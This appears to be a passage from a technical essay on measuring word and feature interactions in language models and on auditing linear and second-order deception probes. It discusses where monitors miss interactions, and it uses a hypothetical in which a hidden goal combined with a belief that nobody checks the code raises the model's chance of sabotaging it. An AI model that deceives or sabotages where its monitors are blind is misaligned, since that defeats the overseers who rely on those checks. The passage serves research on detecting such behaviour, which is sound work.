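Here m records which words the mask keeps, each k stands for a group of words, and F(k) is the strength of that group's term. The term's sign depends on whether the mask keeps an even or odd number of the group's words, so each term is an XOR.

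A 100-word text has 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of words, but usually only a few have a large effect. SPEX finds them by deliberately using aliasing. It tests a small, structured set of masks, so the effects of many groups merge into one sum. If only one group in a sum has a large effect, the sum roughly equals that effect. Extra masks then flip the sign of the sum in a pattern that depends on the group, and SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code to identify the words in the group.

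Kang and colleagues tried SPEX on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. The model had probably reacted to the familiar puzzle instead of the changed one.

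A developer could run SPEX once on the monitored model's output and again on the probe's score. A group of words that makes the model deceive but barely changes the score would be a good candidate for an interaction the monitor misses. The score can depend on interactions between words even when the probe is linear, because the model combines words before the probe is applied to its activations.

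SPEX needs many runs of the model, about 20,000 for a 100-word text, though this is far fewer than the 75 million possible groups of five words. It can also fail if many groups matter at once, and finding an interaction between words does not tell us which internal features are responsible.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It fits boosted decision trees to the outputs for randomly masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large groups of words with strong effects usually contain smaller groups that also have strong effects. In samples from two tasks, removing one word from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time.

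That shortcut can miss the interactions a linear probe can't represent. In a balanced XOR of two words, neither word has an effect by itself, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirm that boosted trees do worse on artificial functions whose large interactions don't contain smaller ones. A developer who suspects an XOR should use SPEX or test the pair directly.

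Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information between tokens. They switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on history questions. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted effects in deeper layers. The 5,000 runs for one group of three layers took about two and a half hours. The experiment measured how the heads work together but did not test whether a probe could detect the result.

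### Reading the interactions inside a probe

A polynomial probe needs no search, because its weights show how much each product adds to the score. For the second-order terms of Oldfield and colleagues, the contribution of coordinates i and j is

cᵢⱼ = 2 (Σ λᵣuᵣᵢuᵣⱼ) zᵢzⱼ

and calculating it takes a few hundred operations and no extra run of the model.

The result is exact but hard to interpret. Oldfield and colleagues applied the formula to a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb. The prompt scored 18.11, and the largest pairs they found each added 0.005, or about 0.03% of the score. Gemma-3-27B's activations have 5,376 coordinates, which make about 14.4 million pairs, and the score depends on very many of them. Rotating the activation space and adjusting the probe to match would also change every pair's contribution without changing the score.

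The contributions would be easier to interpret if the directions were named. In the lie detector with features a and b coded as ±1, the useful term is (a − b)², which contains −2ab. This product adds 2 to the score for every lie and subtracts 2 for every honest answer. Oldfield and colleagues suggest building polynomials from SAE features for this reason, but then the attribution depends on how good those features are. With or without named directions, the attribution describes only what the probe multiplies, not what the model does.

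Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, split the output of a neural network into main effects and a remainder:

y = b + Σ gₖ(xₖ) + G(x)

where b is a constant and G contains the interactions. The method requires the network's final layer to be linear, which is true of the small neural networks used as probes. It runs each input alone, with the others set to their averages, and records the last hidden layer. It then does the same with every input except that one.

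The two sets of hidden activations usually overlap, so ordinary projections would count the shared part twice. An oblique projection avoids this by splitting a vector along directions that are not perpendicular. For example, (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), so an oblique projection assigns 2 to the direction (1, 0). An ordinary projection onto that direction would assign it 3, part of which belongs to (1, 1). In matrix form, the projection is

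P = A(AᵀQA)⁺AᵀQ

where A holds the hidden activations for one input, Q removes everything the other inputs can account for, and ⁺ means a generalised inverse.

In a test on data with known main effects, the method recovered them slightly better than two common alternatives, scoring 0.989 against 0.966 and 0.922. But the true function had no interactions, so the test did not measure whether the method can find them. Even without interactions in the data, the main effects left 2.5% of the variance in the network's output unexplained, so a nonzero remainder does not prove that the data contain an interaction. Caicedo and colleagues report that the size of the remainder was hard to interpret in early experiments, and they leave it to future work.

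Setting up the method took seconds for an image network with 512 hidden units and typically 14 to 25 minutes for networks with 1,280. Separating the remainder into pairs requires another calculation for every pair. Caicedo and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data and image networks and have not yet extended it to transformers.

### Changing two features inside a model

None of these measurements shows that a model uses two features together. To test that, a researcher changes feature A, feature B and both, and compares the results with an unmodified run. If Y is the outcome, the interaction is

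Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(0)

This contrast is zero if the effect of changing both features equals the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Measuring it for one pair takes four runs per prompt. Testing all pairs of 100 features takes 5,051 runs per prompt, because the unmodified run and the single-feature runs can be reused across pairs.

Suppose A is a hidden goal, B is the belief that nobody will check the code, and Y measures how likely the model is to sabotage the code. The table shows four possible results. Each list gives Y for neither feature, A alone, B alone and both, in that order.

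| Logits | Contrast in logits | Probabilities | Contrast in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, −2, 0 | 0 | 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9%, 50% | +28 |
| −1, 1, 1, 3 | 0 | 26.9%, 73.1%, 73.1%, 95.3% | −24 |
| −2.9, −0.6, −0.6, 0.6 | −1.1 | 5%, 35%, 35%, 65% | 0 |
| −3, 2, 2, −3 | −10 | 4.7%, 88.1%, 88.1%, 4.7% | −167 |

In the first two rows, each feature adds 2 to the logit whether or not the other is present. In probabilities, the same features seem to reinforce each other when sabotage is rare and to partly replace each other when it is common. In the third row, the interaction exists only in logits. A researcher who tries both scales and reports the more interesting result can find an interaction almost anywhere, so researchers should choose the scale in advance. Logits are the natural choice for comparison with a linear probe, whose score is a logit.

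The last row is different because adding A makes sabotage more likely without B and less likely with B. No rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order can turn this into a sum of separate effects. An additive score also can't classify this pattern correctly at any threshold, as the XOR example showed. A change in the direction of an effect is therefore more worrying for a monitor than a contrast that is merely nonzero.

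Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, used a related design to look for features that encode relationships between concepts. "Surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", and the hypothesis is that a model stores some of these combinations alongside the concepts themselves. Claflin trained an SAE on the middle layer of a three-billion-parameter model, then trained a second network to use the SAE's features, and products of pairs of them, to predict what the SAE missed.

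Claflin then clamped one feature of this second network to several fixed values and measured how the model's logits changed for four sets of words. Each set was either formal or casual and either emotional or unemotional. "Therefore" was formal and unemotional, and "totally" was casual and emotional. The effects of formality and emotion did not simply add up (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). Clamping the linear part of the network produced no such interaction.

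This is a useful precedent for crossed designs but weak evidence of how common such features are. Claflin chose the feature from 7,500 candidates because it responded most strongly to the experimental conditions, and the p-value would not be significant after adjusting for that many choices. The second network removed only about 23% of the SAE's error, and the products contributed 4.5% of that correction.

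### Backup features

Removing a feature can activate another that takes over its role. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report that some redundant features in language models stay dormant until others are suppressed. Such a takeover can distort the contrast or hide a feature's effect.

Suppose feature A adds 3 to the logit for a truthful answer and feature B adds 2, with no interaction between them. A backup feature C is normally off but adds 2.5 if it switches on. The researcher removes A alone, B alone, and both together.

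| When C switches on | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Whenever A is removed | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Only if A is removed and B remains | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Only if both are removed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | +2.5 |

In the second row, A seems to add only 0.5, so a researcher might dismiss it. In the last two rows, the contrast shows an interaction that never occurs in the intact model, where C is always off. If A and B did interact, a backup could also cancel the interaction and bring the contrast to zero.

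One remedy is to repeat the experiment while holding later features at the values they had in the unmodified run. C then stays off, and the contrast returns to zero in every row. But this also blocks any normal effect that A and B have through those later features, and it can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. If the contrast changes when the later features are not held fixed, the researcher should identify which ones changed before drawing a conclusion about A and B.

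### An audit of a deception probe

A developer can test a deception probe on every combination of the features that might matter, without changing the model's internals. Suppose a model answers factual questions in two roles. In the plain role, the user takes each answer literally. In the reversed role, the user and the model have agreed that every answer means its opposite. An answer is deceptive if it is false in the plain role or true in the reversed role, so the label is an XOR of truth and role.

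Two truth values, two roles and four topics (say medicine, finance, history and software) make 16 cells. With 150 examples in each, the test set has 2,400. Each fact should appear in all four combinations of truth and role. Truth, role and topic then each predict deception with an AUROC of 0.5, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only one of them.

Before fitting anything, the developer should check that the model knows the facts and can predict what the user will conclude in each role, because otherwise some "lies" will be mistakes. Writing the answers in advance makes it easy to fill every cell, but the activations then show how the model processes someone else's answers, so at least part of the test set should be answers the model chose itself.

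The developer first fits a linear probe on the plain role in three topics and scores it on the fourth topic in both roles. They then refit the probe on both roles in the same three topics, keeping the total number of examples the same, since an improvement might otherwise only reflect more data. They also fit a second-order probe on the same examples, layer and tokens, choosing its penalty just as carefully. They repeat the procedure with each topic held out in turn.

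The table shows how to interpret the AUROCs on the held-out topic.

| Linear, fitted on plain role, tested on reversed role | Linear, fitted and tested on both roles | Second-order, fitted and tested on both roles | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The probe already handles the change of role |
| Near 0 | High | High | The model stores the combination, but the original data hid it. Keep the linear probe and add the missing cells |
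| Near 0 | Near 0.5 | High | The activations contain truth and role but not their combination. Use a second-order probe or a later layer |
| Near 0 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The role may be missing from these activations, or the second-order probe may need more data |

In the last case, the developer can fit a separate linear probe for role. If that probe works, the activations contain the information and the second-order probe probably needs more examples. If it fails, another layer or a later token is a better place to look. A probe that does well on new examples from the three fitted topics but badly on the fourth has probably learned cues specific to the first three.

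A harder test leaves one combination of truth and role out of the training data, such as true answers in the reversed role. All examples of that combination are deceptive, so the developer needs honest examples from the other combinations to calculate an AUROC. Failure doesn't show that the probe needs interaction terms, because the other three combinations don't determine how to score the fourth, and a second-order probe can fail too. Success would be strong evidence that the model has a prominent direction for deception itself.

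The average score in each cell can also reveal an interaction. Suppose a linear probe's averages are −2 for true answers and 2 for false ones in the plain role, and 1.5 and −1.5 in the reversed role. False answers then score 4 higher than true ones in the plain role and 3 lower in the reversed role. The probe can't produce that reversal from separate signals for truth and role, so the model must have combined them. The developer should also compare recall between cells.

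If only the second-order probe works, it may be using the squares of coordinates instead of an interaction. To check, the developer can find directions for truth and role, then fit two small classifiers on the projections onto those directions, one with the squares of both projections added and the other with their product added. If the product helps and the squares do not, that is good evidence that truth and role interact.

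### Correlated activations and small samples

Correlation between two inputs can create a false interaction because, when the inputs are similar, their product is close to the square of either one. If x₁ and x₂ are normal with a correlation of 0.95, then x₁² and x₁x₂ have a correlation of 0.97. A classifier can therefore use the product in place of x₁² and predict almost as well. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a very accurate classifier can contain such interactions when they are absent from the process it models.

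Correlation can also hide a real interaction. If two features agree in 98% of 1,000 examples, they differ in only 20. A probe can get all 20 wrong and still be 98% accurate. Crossing truth and role removes the correlation between those two features, but the false answers might still be longer than the true ones, or the reversed role might need a longer prompt. The developer has to match such properties separately.

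Interactions take more examples to measure precisely than main effects do. Suppose scores within each of the four truth-and-role combinations have a standard deviation of 1, and each combination has 100 independent examples. The main effect of truth, averaged over the two roles, has a standard error of 0.1, while the contrast has a standard error of 0.2. Measuring the contrast as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many examples. Fifty rewordings of one fact provide much less evidence than 50 different facts. All versions of a fact should go in either the fitting data or the test data, not both.

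Testing many pairs produces false positives. A set of 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so about 250 would pass a 5% significance test even if none of them interacted. A developer can use a much stricter threshold or retest the pairs with the strongest apparent interactions on new data.

Second-order probes have the same problem with small samples, since they can fit a huge number of products. Oldfield and colleagues did not test their probe on small datasets and expect it to need a stronger penalty on them. Keeping only the 50 directions along which activations vary most reduces the number of squares and products from 33.6 million to 1,275. But this could discard a weak direction that matters. A second-order probe might then do no better than a linear one, even though the full activations contain the interaction.

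Friedman and Popescu's comparison with artificial labels can also help test whether the second-order probe's improvement is due to chance. The developer draws new labels from the linear probe's predicted probabilities, refits both probes on them, and records how much better the second-order probe does on held-out examples. After repeating this, say, 100 times, the developer compares the results with the improvement on the real labels. If the real improvement is larger than nearly all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. A small improvement does not rule out an interaction, especially if the rarest combination has only a handful of examples.
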